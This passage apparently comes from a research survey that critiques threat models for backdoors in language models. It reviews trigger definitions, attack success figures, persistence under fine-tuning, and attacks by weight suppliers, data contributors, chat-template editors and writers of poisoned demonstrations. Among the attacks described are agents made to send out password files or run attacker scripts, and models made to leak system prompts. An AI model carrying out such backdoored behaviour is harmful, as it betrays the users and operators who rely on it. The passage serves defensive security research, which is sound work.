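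The third premise does not always hold. A company may put a language model behind one fixed prompt, pass it one field of text and accept only "allow" or "block" in return. That system is close to a classifier, and the classical threat model describes it well enough, as long as the company wrote the prompt and nobody else can change it. The argument is stronger the more users write their own prompts, or the more the system retrieves documents and calls tools.

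There is direct evidence for the fourth premise. Kandpal and colleagues found that the success of a single backdoor varied between prompts for the same task, though they tested small models from 2023 or earlier. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, the persona disappeared when the researchers added tagged counterexamples.

The strongest objection is that the 2017 definition already covers prompt-dependent backdoors, since Gu and colleagues put no limit on what the trigger predicate $\mathcal{P}$ can test. If $x$ is the whole prompt, then $\mathcal{P}(x)$ can be 1 when the system prompt mentions film reviews and the user's text contains "Instance". The predicate can also cover the attack in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* that splits the trigger between the instruction and the input. The label function $l$ can return a paragraph instead of a class. *Unreal Thinking* uses a similar formula,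 in which a prompt with an appended trigger maps to the output the attacker wants. On this view, prompt-dependence is a property of some triggers, and the classical model needs no replacement.

The objection is right about weight backdoors, because the formula in the definition can be extended to them. The definition doesn't cover context backdoors, however, because Gu and colleagues also require an honest network to answer triggered inputs differently from the attacker's network. In a context backdoor the attacked network is honest, so the two networks give the same answer to the same whole prompt, and the requirement fails whenever the attack succeeds. Comparing the suspect prompt with an honest version of it would repair the definition, but then $x$ is no longer a single input. Someone has to specify which part the attacker wrote and what an honest writer would have put there.

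Even for weight backdoors, the stretched formula doesn't specify who can produce the prompts in $\mathcal{P}$, which a threat model needs to include. The formula can be the same whether the trigger phrase appears in the system prompt or on a web page. But an attacker may need a developer's access to put the phrase in the system prompt, while anyone who can publish a web page may be able to activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by separating the instruction from the data and placing the trigger in the data.

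Success is also ambiguous. The 2017 condition applies to every $x$ with $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$, which for whole prompts includes requests to translate the review, count its words or ignore it. No backdoor is likely to satisfy that, so experimenters measure an average over prompts they choose. Suppose a backdoor works on 95% of triggered reviews under one prompt and 40% under another. If users divide equally between the prompts, the ASR is 67.5%. If nine in ten use the first, it is 89.5%. An attacker who must succeed under either prompt can rely on only 40%.

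The same difficulty applies to normal behaviour. With whole prompts, the user's validation set would have to contain other tasks, and the user would have to decide how to weight them. A model could pass on film reviews even though the tampering had damaged its German, and the user would discover this only if the set included translation.

A threat model that leaves these details unspecified cannot support a security claim about a prompted model, because two people could test the same weights with the same trigger under different prompts and correctly report attack success rates of 40% and 95%. The classical definition was never meant to list every prompt, so it is fair to read it as leaving these details for each study to fill in.

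## The first threat model for in-context learning

Until 2023, most research on backdoors in language models dealt with models that performed a single task or that a user would retrain for one. Kandpal and colleagues wrote a threat model for language models that users steer only through the prompt. They had two objections to the classical threat model.

One classical assumption is that the model performs a single task. This holds for a film-review classifier, which has no other skills to damage, but a language model performs different tasks depending on the prompt. Its attacker has to choose one task to corrupt and leave the others intact, since a sudden drop in translation quality, for example, may reveal the attack.

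The other objection is that the classical model assumes a fixed inference procedure. With in-context learning, the attacker doesn't know how the user will write the prompt. An attacker may plant the backdoor using prompts that end in "Sentiment:", but the user may instead ask "Should I recommend the movie?" and expect "Yes" or "No".

### What the attacker has to achieve

The attacker starts with a pretrained model with parameters $\theta$ and chooses a target task $T$, a function $t$ that adds the trigger to a text, and a target class $y_t$. As before, $F$ is the predicted class, $p$ the prompt format, $l$ the label function, and $\mathbf{x}_c, \mathbf{y}_c$ the texts and classes of the demonstrations. The attacker must produce new parameters $\hat{\theta}$ that meet three criteria for all reasonable choices of $p$, $l$ and the demonstrations.

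Attack success requires the model to give the target class on triggered examples of the target task:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[F_{\hat{\theta}}(t(x);\, p, l, \mathbf{x}_c, \mathbf{y}_c) = y_t\big] \approx 1$$

Clean accuracy requires the backdoored model to be at least as accurate as the original on untriggered examples of that task:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[F_{\hat{\theta}}(x;\, p, l, \mathbf{x}_c, \mathbf{y}_c) = y\big] \;\geq\; P_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[F_{\theta}(x;\, p, l, \mathbf{x}_c, \mathbf{y}_c) = y\big]$$

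Auxiliary task performance requires it to do at least as well as the original on every other task $T_{aux}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T_{aux}}\, S\big(F_{\hat{\theta}}(x;\, p, l, \mathbf{x}_c, \mathbf{y}_c),\, y\big) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T_{aux}}\, S\big(F_{\theta}(x;\, p, l, \mathbf{x}_c, \mathbf{y}_c),\, y\big)$$

Here $S$ is a score suited to the task, which is accuracy for classification and BLEU for translation. BLEU is a standard measure, from 0 to 100, of how closely a translation matches a human one. The auxiliary inputs contain no trigger, so the criteria don't specify what the model should output when a translation request contains the trigger.

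The last two criteria use the original model as the reference model. A company that downloads an altered copy of a public model could check both criteria by running the copy and the original side by side, which the user in *BadNets* could not do.

The demanding part is the phrase "for all reasonable choices", because a high average over prompts does not satisfy it.

### Planting the backdoor

In the experiments, the attacker fine-tunes a public model, because few attackers could afford to train one from scratch. The fine-tuning data mixes clean examples of the target task with triggered examples that carry the target label. All the examples use the same prompt format and set of label words.

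The training objective has two parts. One rewards the model for giving the right label on clean examples and the attacker's label on triggered ones. The other penalises the new weights for moving away from the original ones, and a constant sets the balance between the two parts. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and it also helped the backdoor carry over to new prompts. When Kandpal and colleagues trained without it, the model learned the backdoor for the training prompt but did not always apply it under other prompts.

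They planted backdoors in GPT-Neo (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). These were strong public models for their size in 2023 but are small and old now. The four target tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST2, 2 classes), the topic of news articles (AG News, 4 classes), the type of answer a question calls for (TREC, 6 classes) and the subject of encyclopedia entries (DBPedia, 14 classes). The trigger was a single token, drawn at random from the vocabulary and inserted at a random place in the text.

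Each test prompt contained four demonstrations, too few to show every class in TREC or DBPedia. The test prompts differed from the training prompt in format, label words or both. Kandpal and colleagues wrote twelve such prompts for sentiment, but only one for each of the other tasks.

### Results against the three criteria

The table gives each backdoored model's results, with the change from the original model in brackets. The fifth column shows the largest drop in accuracy on any of the other three classification tasks.

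| Target task | Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | Largest loss on another classification task | German–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1.3B | 48% (+17) | 89% (+9) | −1 | 11.90 (−5.79) |
| Sentiment | 2.7B | 99% (+95) | 84% (+18) | none | 21.66 (−2.59) |
| Sentiment | 6B | 100% (+97) | 91% (−1) | −22 | 11.76 (−16.75) |
| News topic | 1.3B | 62% (+28) | 79% (+14) | −8 | 14.63 (−3.06) |
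| News topic | 2.7B | 90% (+50) | 60% (+13) | −6 | 19.11 (−5.14) |
| News topic | 6B | 59% (+49) | 77% (−5) | −25 | 19.02 (−9.50) |
| DBPedia | 1.3B | 2% (+1) | 15% (−24) | −17 | 15.64 (−2.05) |
| DBPedia | 2.7B | 9% (+8) | 87% (+22) | −14 | 22.10 (−2.14) |
| DBPedia | 6B | 81% (+78) | 94% (+19) | −32 | 19.89 (−8.63) |
| Question type | 1.3B | 59% (+58) | 69% (+20) | −8 | 17.95 (+0.26) |
| Question type | 2.7B | 37% (+37) | 71% (+53) | −14 | 22.90 (−1.35) |
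| Question type | 6B | 100% (+98) | 86% (+32) | −14 | 20.63 (−7.88) |

Only three of the twelve models came close to an attack success rate of 100%. On DBPedia, the attack succeeded only 2% and 9% of the time at the two smaller model sizes. The success rate did not always rise with model size. It fell from 90% to 59% on news topics between 2.7B and 6B parameters, and from 59% to 37% on question types between 1.3B and 2.7B.

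Nine of the twelve models meet the clean-accuracy criterion, most of them easily, because the attacker's data included correctly labelled examples of the target task. A user who compared accuracies would have reason to prefer the backdoored copy. One of the three failures misses by a single percentage point, which may be noise.

The models do worst on the auxiliary criterion. All twelve lost performance on at least one other task, so none of them meets the criteria under a strict reading. Eleven lost some ability to translate. The 6B sentiment backdoor, whose ASR looks perfect, cut the translation score by 16.75 points from about 28.5, leaving 41% of the original performance.

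A strict reading may be unfair, since a one-point drop would not alarm anyone. Kandpal and colleagues say that most of the models keep at least 75% of their original performance on auxiliary tasks. Seven models meet that threshold on every auxiliary task in the table. All four 6B models miss it because they lost more than a quarter of their translation score. The 2.7B sentiment model comes closest to a full success, with an ASR of 99%, higher clean accuracy and a loss of 2.59 BLEU points.

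Attacks on the 6B models therefore had some of the highest success rates and caused the most conspicuous damage, though a buyer who tested only the target task would have missed the damage.

### Twelve ways to ask about a film

The strongest evidence that a backdoor can carry over to new prompts comes from the sentiment task. With the 6B model, the ASR was above 90% on all twelve unseen prompts. The smaller models' backdoors also worked on unseen prompts, but their success varied more between prompts.

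Clean accuracy and ASR also rose together across the prompts. For each model, the most accurate prompt had nearly the highest ASR. A plausible explanation is that both are high when a prompt gets the model to perform the task it was fine-tuned on. People who use these models usually try several prompts and keep the most accurate, so they would tend to choose one under which the backdoor works well.

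The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The DBPedia backdoor at 2.7B had a clean accuracy of 87% and an ASR of 9%, so the model could clearly do the task, but the trigger hardly affected it. The unseen prompt used different label words from the training prompt, such as "businesses" instead of "Company", and the model may have learned to connect the trigger with the old word more than with the class.

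Twelve prompts are also a small sample for a claim about all reasonable prompts. Even if they had been a random sample of the prompts users write, twelve successes out of twelve would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with the backdoor falling below the 90% mark on up to 22% of prompts. But the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and they varied the format and the label words but not the choice of demonstrations, which the criteria also cover.

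### Which prompts are reasonable

No backdoor could work under every possible prompt, so the requirement needs a limit. Kandpal and colleagues restrict it to prompts that achieve "non-trivial accuracy" on the target task. This is sensible, since users abandon prompts that don't work, but Kandpal and colleagues give no threshold and don't specify which model's accuracy counts.

Whether an attack passes can depend on which model the tester uses to decide if a prompt is reasonable. On DBPedia, planting the backdoor lowered the 1.3B model's accuracy under the unseen prompt from 39% to 15%, while guessing among the 14 classes would get about 7%. If a tester sets the threshold at 20% and applies it to the original model, the prompt is reasonable and the attack fails the clean-accuracy criterion by 24 points. If the tester applies the same threshold to the backdoored model, the prompt is excluded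 and the test misses the drop, so an attacker could get a better result by damaging accuracy more.

For clean accuracy, then, the threshold should apply to the original model, which the attacker cannot alter. The choice is less clear for attack success. Victims choose prompts by testing them on the model they have, the backdoored one, so its accuracy better predicts which prompts they will use.

The limit also doesn't carry over directly to auxiliary tasks. Accuracy on film reviews doesn't show whether a translation prompt is reasonable, so each auxiliary task needs its own threshold. A translation prompt that barely worked on the original model would have hidden the 16.75-point loss.

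### Two defences

Kandpal and colleagues tried one defence for users who have the model's weights and another for users who can only send prompts. The first was to fine-tune the backdoored model on ordinary text. About 500 steps were enough, compared with roughly 400,000 for the original pretraining, and training the backdoor for longer did not increase the number needed. For a 2.7B model with a sentiment backdoor, the results depended on the text used for fine-tuning.

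| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 83% |
| Backdoored | 97% | 93% |
| After fine-tuning on OpenWebText | 13% | 86% |
| After fine-tuning on BooksCorpus | 6% | 87% |
| After fine-tuning on Wikitext-103 | 37% | 73% |

Fine-tuning on books returned the ASR to its original level. Fine-tuning on Wikitext-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles, left the ASR at 37% and reduced accuracy to ten points below the original model's. The other two datasets also removed most of the accuracy gained from the attacker's training. This suggests that the defence undid much of the attacker's fine-tuning, rather than just the backdoor. The attacker in this test also did not try to resist the defence, although the usual advice is to assume that an attacker knows the defence.

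In the other defence, Kandpal and colleagues inserted the trigger into some of the demonstrations but kept the correct labels, to show the model that the trigger was irrelevant. The ASR fell as they added the trigger to more demonstrations, and it fell further in the smaller models. Tagged counterexamples also suppressed the GPT-4.1 persona that Berczi and colleagues studied, so the effect is not confined to small models. But a user needs to know the trigger to write such a prompt, and Kandpal and colleagues found no successful defence that relied on prompts alone.

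The result also counts against the attack by its own criteria, which require the backdoor to work under any reasonable prompt. A prompt with triggered demonstrations is reasonable if it still gets good accuracy. A user would rarely write one by chance when the trigger is a random token, but if the trigger were a common word, correctly labeled demonstrations containing it would be ordinary.

### Newer models and unfamiliar prompts

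Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether backdoors in newer models carry over to new contexts, but they vary different parts of the context. *BEAT* (2025), which studies agents that act on what they see, tested a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with a system prompt that another model had reworded. The ASR was 65.9%, slightly lower than with the original prompt. This is a mild test because it used only one rewrite, which kept the meaning and all the important details.

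*MetaBackdoor* (2026) involves a larger change of context. Its backdoor makes a model reveal its system prompt when the user's query exceeds a certain length. The poisoned data contained ten common system prompts, but the model also revealed prompts that were not in the data, so it had learned to repeat its current system prompt rather than just memorising the ten.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, reports the broadest test. The attacker can add documents to the pretraining data but knows nothing about the later training, the system prompt, the tools or the chat template. This comes close to the "all reasonable prompts" requirement, since the backdoor has to work in a setting the attacker cannot foresee.

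They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on data that was 0.1% poison, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands in a terminal. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They tested it on about 1,000 new prompts per trigger, in a chat template that never appeared in the poison. One trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could already exist on the victim's computer. The test used new paths.

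| Model size | Success with file path | Success with rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are for poisoned documents that state the rule in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations with a backdoored assistant were less effective in most configurations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a fact from prose that it can apply anywhere, whereas the pattern it learns from a sample conversation is tied to a format. The 2023 attack used a single format for all its training examples, which may partly explain its uneven results.

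The success rates are not comparable with those from 2023 because Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if any run contained the malicious command. A rate of 92.7% is therefore possible even if only about 3% of all runs were malicious. They justify the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

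This attack did much better on auxiliary performance than its predecessor. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On shell tasks after the full training, they scored higher on one measure of accuracy (67.2% to 64.6%) and slightly lower on another (11.5% to 11.9%). They would fail the strict criterion because of that 0.4-point deficit, so the criterion needs a stated tolerance.

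Both papers found that backdoors generalized better in larger models, but neither tested a model with more than 6 billion parameters. In chat models from 2023, the effect of size depended on the attacker's aim. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, tested five ways of poisoning the fine-tuning data of Llama 2. Average success at slanting the sentiment of the model's writing rose from 33% at 7 billion parameters to 57% at 13 billion, while average success at making it refuse went from 92% to 90%.

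### Does later training remove the backdoor?

The 500-step result suggested that anyone with the weights could clean a model with little training, and later work supports this for some backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Further fine-tuning on about 100,000 clean examples brought the ASR close to zero.

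They also tested a simple form of alignment training on models that switched from English to German after a trigger. The training examples were German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of them greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, though some of it remained, and a similar procedure brought the ASR of a 6.9-billion-parameter model close to zero. However, this training directly countered the attacker's chosen behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know that behaviour may not have suitable examples.

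Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence on persistence inconclusive. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), backdoors in Anthropic's models survived standard safety training, especially in larger models that wrote out hidden reasoning before answering. Fine-tuning on safe answers removed the backdoors better than the other methods did, mainly in the smaller models.

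*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that representative attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. It also introduces an attack designed to survive fine-tuning on tasks the attacker doesn't know in advance. A defence that works on an ordinary backdoor may therefore fail against one designed to persist.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured both kinds in agents that fix software. A comment in the code makes the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The attacker knows the agent's task and the software that runs it, but cannot access the developer's training data. The developer first fine-tunes the model for 3,000 steps on successful examples of the task, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards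 the agent for solving problems. Before this training, the ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 100%.

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. The ordinary backdoor survived about as well in the largest model as in the smallest, although the comparison is imperfect because the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. The strengthened backdoor survived better at 7B and 30B than at 3B.

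To explain the losses, Zhan and colleagues considered a single step of the developer's training. Let $\tilde{\theta}$ be the released parameters, $\theta'$ the parameters after the step and $\eta$ the learning rate. Let $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output. $G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and of the developer's loss, meaning the directions in which each rises fastest. To a first approximation,

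$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\tilde{\theta}) - \eta\, G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}$$

A step that improves the honest task also strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes their product positive, and weakens it if they point in opposing directions. The gradients opposed each other for the ordinary backdoor at all three sizes and were slightly aligned for the strengthened one. The formula describes one small step, so it cannot predict the result of 3,000 steps, but it helps explain why the choice of fine-tuning data matters.

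The same experiments show how much persistence can depend on context. The figures above come from tests that put the trigger at a random point in the agent's work. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point instead, the success rate after fine-tuning was 2% rather than 20% for the ordinary 7B backdoor, and 34% rather than 74% for the strengthened one. A developer who tested only early triggers could have concluded that fine-tuning had removed the ordinary backdoor.

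In the 30B attack, the ordinary backdoor also reduced the number of test problems the model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. The backdoored model would have badly failed the clean-accuracy criterion, and a developer who knew the original model's score would have noticed the drop.

Hu and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning exposed their file-path backdoor instead of eroding it. The backdoor was barely visible after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the chat template, so testing only the base model would have missed most of it. It appeared once clean fine-tuning had taught the template, at 92.0% in the 4B model, and stayed near that level through two more stages of training, one of them on safety preferences. Nothing in the clean data contradicted the planted rule, whereas the German questions had contradicted the language switch.

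Safety training can even introduce a backdoor. In on-policy distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's assessment of the student's own answers. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) found that students of a backdoored teacher became safer on ordinary harmful requests but also acquired the teacher's backdoor. At low poisoning rates, the backdoor transferred less strongly when the teacher was larger than the student.

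Defences that target backdoors work better, but they have limits too. Li and colleagues found seven existing defences largely ineffective, particularly against jailbreak backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues greatly reduced unknown backdoors by planting a known one and training it away. Their method assumes that the defender knows the attacker's goal.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026) examined that approach in 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters. Planting the known backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger began to set off the known backdoor's action. Training the known backdoor away then removed most of the surviving originals, and the original's ASR fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Between the two steps, a low ASR for the original action can be misleading,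 because the original trigger may now set off the known backdoor's action instead.

Anyone who claims that fine-tuning removes a backdoor therefore needs to state the data, the amount of training and the contexts in which they tested the model afterwards. Kandpal and colleagues' figure of 500 steps comes from one attack on small models that were already public in 2023, and the attacker did not plan for such fine-tuning.

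## What the attacker can access

The attacker in Kandpal and colleagues' threat model fine-tunes the weights, publishes them and then cannot control how anyone prompts the model. Many possible attackers have different access. Some supply only part of the training data. Others never change the weights but write part of the context, and continue to do so after deployment. This violates the classical assumption that the attacker's access ends at deployment.

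### Suppliers of weights

Whoever trains a model can store in it any rule that training can teach. This supplier usually cannot choose the buyer's system prompt, documents or later training, but may not need to. The attacker in *RAGLeak* (2026) supplies the model for a retrieval system, which looks up passages in a company's private documents and adds them to the context. For a query $\tilde{q}$ and a document collection $K$, with $R(\tilde{q}, K)$ as the retrieved passages, the attacker trains the model towards the output

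$$y^{\star}(\tilde{q}, K) = \begin{cases} y^{b} & \text{if the trigger is not in } \tilde{q} \\ \mathrm{Enc}(R(\tilde{q}, K)) & \text{if the trigger is in } \tilde{q} \end{cases}$$

where $y^b$ is the ordinary answer and $\mathrm{Enc}$ encodes the passages. The attacker does not alter the documents or the retrieval software. Because the rule refers to whatever the context contains, it can apply to documents that nobody had written when the attacker trained the model. The attacker still needs a way to read the answers, for instance by using the application as an ordinary customer.

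A supplier can also attack a model indirectly. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026), the attacker publishes a backdoored teacher model, and somebody else uses it to train a student. The attacker does not control the student's training settings or directly give it malicious labels. Under the threat model, however, the trigger may appear very occasionally in the training prompts, and those prompts may come from the teacher's publisher, in which case the attacker supplies data as well as weights.

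A company that rents out a model over the internet keeps the weights and can change them, or its own system message, at any time, so the classical assumption fails for its customers. Deliberate sabotage by a large provider seems unlikely because discovery could ruin its business, though a little-known publisher of fine-tuned models has less to lose. An employee or intruder with the provider's access could make the same changes.

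### People who supply training data

A data contributor has much less control. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned instruction tuning, the attacker adds a few instruction–response pairs to an otherwise clean dataset, but cannot change the pretrained weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data, and has no access to the system prompts that people use later. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the attacker is an outside firm that supplies a small fraction of the fine-tuning data. This attacker has no access to inputs at inference time either, so the trigger, an emotional style, has to arrive in text that other people write. This level of access is realistic because organisations outsource data preparation and use crowdsourced examples.

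Some contributors can change the labels of training examples but not the images. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) studies an attacker with this access. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, corrupting 2% of the labels gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8%, although no training image contained the trigger. The method chooses wrong labels that change the network during training in roughly the same way as images containing the trigger would.

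A crowd worker who labels pictures is in this position. The nearest equivalent for a language model is someone who writes completions, the answers the model learns to give, for prompts that somebody else chose. Jha and colleagues' result shows that clean inputs don't prove the data is clean, but it comes from image classifiers. An attacker has more freedom when writing a completion than when choosing among ten labels, though a reviewer also has more to notice.

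The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that replaces only the task instruction and leaves the accompanying data and labels unchanged. A buyer who checks only the labels would miss this attack, just as checking only the inputs would miss an attack on the labels.

Contributors also have no control over the rest of the dataset, and clean data in it can make poisoned examples more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that, in several settings, a small set of poisoned examples failed to plant a backdoor by itself but reliably planted one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Poisoned examples share many features, and the clean ones help the model identify the trigger as the feature that matters. A buyer who tests one contributor's data in isolation could therefore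 approve examples that later plant a backdoor.

### Distributors of model files

Developers of open models typically release the weights at full precision. Other people compress them into smaller files that run on ordinary machines, often in the GGUF format, which packs the weights, settings and chat template together. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026.

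Their attacker downloads such a file, edits the template and publishes the result, without changing the weights, seeing any training data or entering the victim's systems. If the user's latest message includes a chosen phrase, the edited template puts the attacker's instruction ahead of the application's system prompt. Otherwise, it produces the same prompt as the original, so a test without the phrase cannot expose the backdoor.

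Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions using clean and altered templates, each with and without the trigger phrase. The attacker's instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Mean accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no phrase. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points on average, while the two together reduced it to 14.8%. With both, the Qwen models remained the most accurate, at 25.3%, while Llama 3.1 70B fell to 0.2%.

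No one tampered with the weights, and the models followed an instruction that appeared legitimate. Fogel and colleagues expect models that follow instructions more faithfully to be more vulnerable, but they acknowledge that their data show only a correlation.

Results varied more for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the altered template achieved the attacker's goal in 69% of triggered cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. The defence tested on AgentDojo, which marks off outside text, made no measurable difference because the attacker's instruction was in the system message. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the rate for Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

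Hugging Face's automated scans raised no warning about the researchers' own poisoned uploads. A careful user can compare a downloaded template with the original developer's version, but companies often customise templates for good reasons, so a difference does not prove an attack. Two of the four authors work for Pillar Security, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the finding that this weakness is undefended. The other two work for Fujitsu's research arm. The accuracy results depend less on trusting the authors, because the experiment includes the comparisons needed to attribute the drop to the template.

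The paper also compares what four kinds of attack require. The table restates its main entries.

| | Poisoned training | Altered system prompt | Direct prompt injection | Altered template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs access to training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Needs control of the deployment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Needs access while the model runs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes the weights | Yes | No | No | No |
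| Persists after the model reloads | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The template attack requires a victim to download the altered file, which direct prompt injection does not. The comparison omits this requirement, so the template attack appears to need no access at all. The first column also combines people who run the training with people who contribute a few examples to it. An altered system prompt may well persist after a reload if the application stores it in a file, so that entry depends on the deployment.

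### Writers of demonstrations and system prompts

An attacker who writes the context doesn't need to change the weights or the template. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) introduced ICLAttack, which puts the rule in the demonstrations. They assume that the attacker has access to the whole deployment, including the construction of the context, while users may only submit queries.

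ICLAttack has two variants. In one, the attacker adds a neutral sentence about watching a film to some of the negative demonstrations. The model then tends to answer "negative" when a user's review contains the same sentence. In the other, the trigger is the prompt format. The attacker rewrites some negative demonstrations in a special format. When the software puts a user's review into that format, without changing its text, the model answers "negative" whatever the review says. If the software always used the special format, the classifier would call nearly everything negative and fail any test, so the attacker has to control when the software uses it. The sentence variant does not require this control.

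All the demonstrations have correct labels in both variants, so an owner who checks the labels will find no errors. The trigger never appears beside a positive label, and the model picks up the association.

Zhao and colleagues report an average attack success rate (ASR) of 95.0% across three datasets on OPT, a family of open models from 2022. The separate results for models of 1.3 to 30 billion parameters average slightly more, about 96%. They include several scores of 100% on OLID, a dataset for detecting offensive language, but these are weak evidence that the attack works. The published percentages fit a test set of 858 messages, 619 of them in the attacker's target class. A model that gave every message the target label would have a clean accuracy of 72.1% and an ASR of 100%. The OPT models' accuracy without any attack was between 72.1% and 76.7%, so some of them may already have been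 giving nearly every message the target label. The paper gives no success rate for clean demonstrations, which would show whether they were. On the other two datasets, film reviews and news topics, the average ASR is still about 95%.

Newer models proved harder to attack when *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) repeated ICLAttack while testing a defence. The table compares success rates on film reviews before any defence was applied.

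| Model | Zhao and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 97.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 98.4% | 71.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | not tested | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | not tested | 47.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 7.2% |

GPT-3.5 misclassified 4.7% of ordinary reviews, so an ASR of 6.9% is barely distinguishable from its normal error rate. The large gaps for GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-J suggest that the attack is sensitive to the choice of demonstrations, a limitation that Zhao and colleagues list.

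Poisoned demonstrations with wrong labels have worked on commercial models. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used 16 film reviews as demonstrations and "positive" as the target label. When the trigger was a meaningless word, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 depended on how the researchers built the set of demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
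| 16 random reviews, 8 of them triggered and labelled positive | 17% | 11% |
| 16 negative reviews, 8 of them triggered and relabelled positive | 30% | 89% |
| 16 random reviews, all triggered and labelled positive | 55% | 71% |

GPT-4 probably scored high in the second row because the trigger predicts the label perfectly there and the sentiment of the reviews does not predict it at all. The effect of the examples' order is unclear because the paper's text and results table disagree. According to the text, poisoned examples worked better when placed last, next to the user's review, but the table shows higher success when they came first.

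An attacker who writes the task description can state the rule directly. Adding a sentence that does this to the first arrangement raised the attack's success rate from 11% to 100% on GPT-4 and from 17% to 35% on GPT-3.5. GPT-4's clean accuracy was still about 95%.

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) poisons demonstrations that include step-by-step reasoning. In the poisoned demonstrations, the question contains a trigger and the reasoning contains one extra step, such as multiplying the result by a fixed number. Averaged over six sets of reasoning problems, GPT-4 included the extra step in 97.0% of its answers to questions with the trigger, and GPT-3.5 did so in 85.1%. Fewer answers reached the exact result that the attacker wanted. With one trigger on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 included the step 79.2% of the time and gave the intended answer 60.1% of the time. In Ren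 and colleagues' tests of the same attack on Llama 2 7B, the rates were 86.3% and 8.3%. A model has to solve the original problem correctly for the extra step to produce the attacker's number, so weaker models often give a different one.

### Does such an attacker need a backdoor?

Someone who controls the whole deployment could replace the model or change its answers after it gives them, which would be more direct than planting a hidden rule in the demonstrations. This objection applies to ICLAttack as Zhao and colleagues describe it, especially to the variant that switches the prompt format.

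It is weaker for attackers who control only part of the context. Ren and colleagues mention shared prompt templates and agent systems, where users might not write all the demonstrations. A person who adds examples to a public library cannot edit the answers of an application that uses it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a similar attack on retrieval systems, which achieved a high success rate by poisoning very few database entries, without any training.

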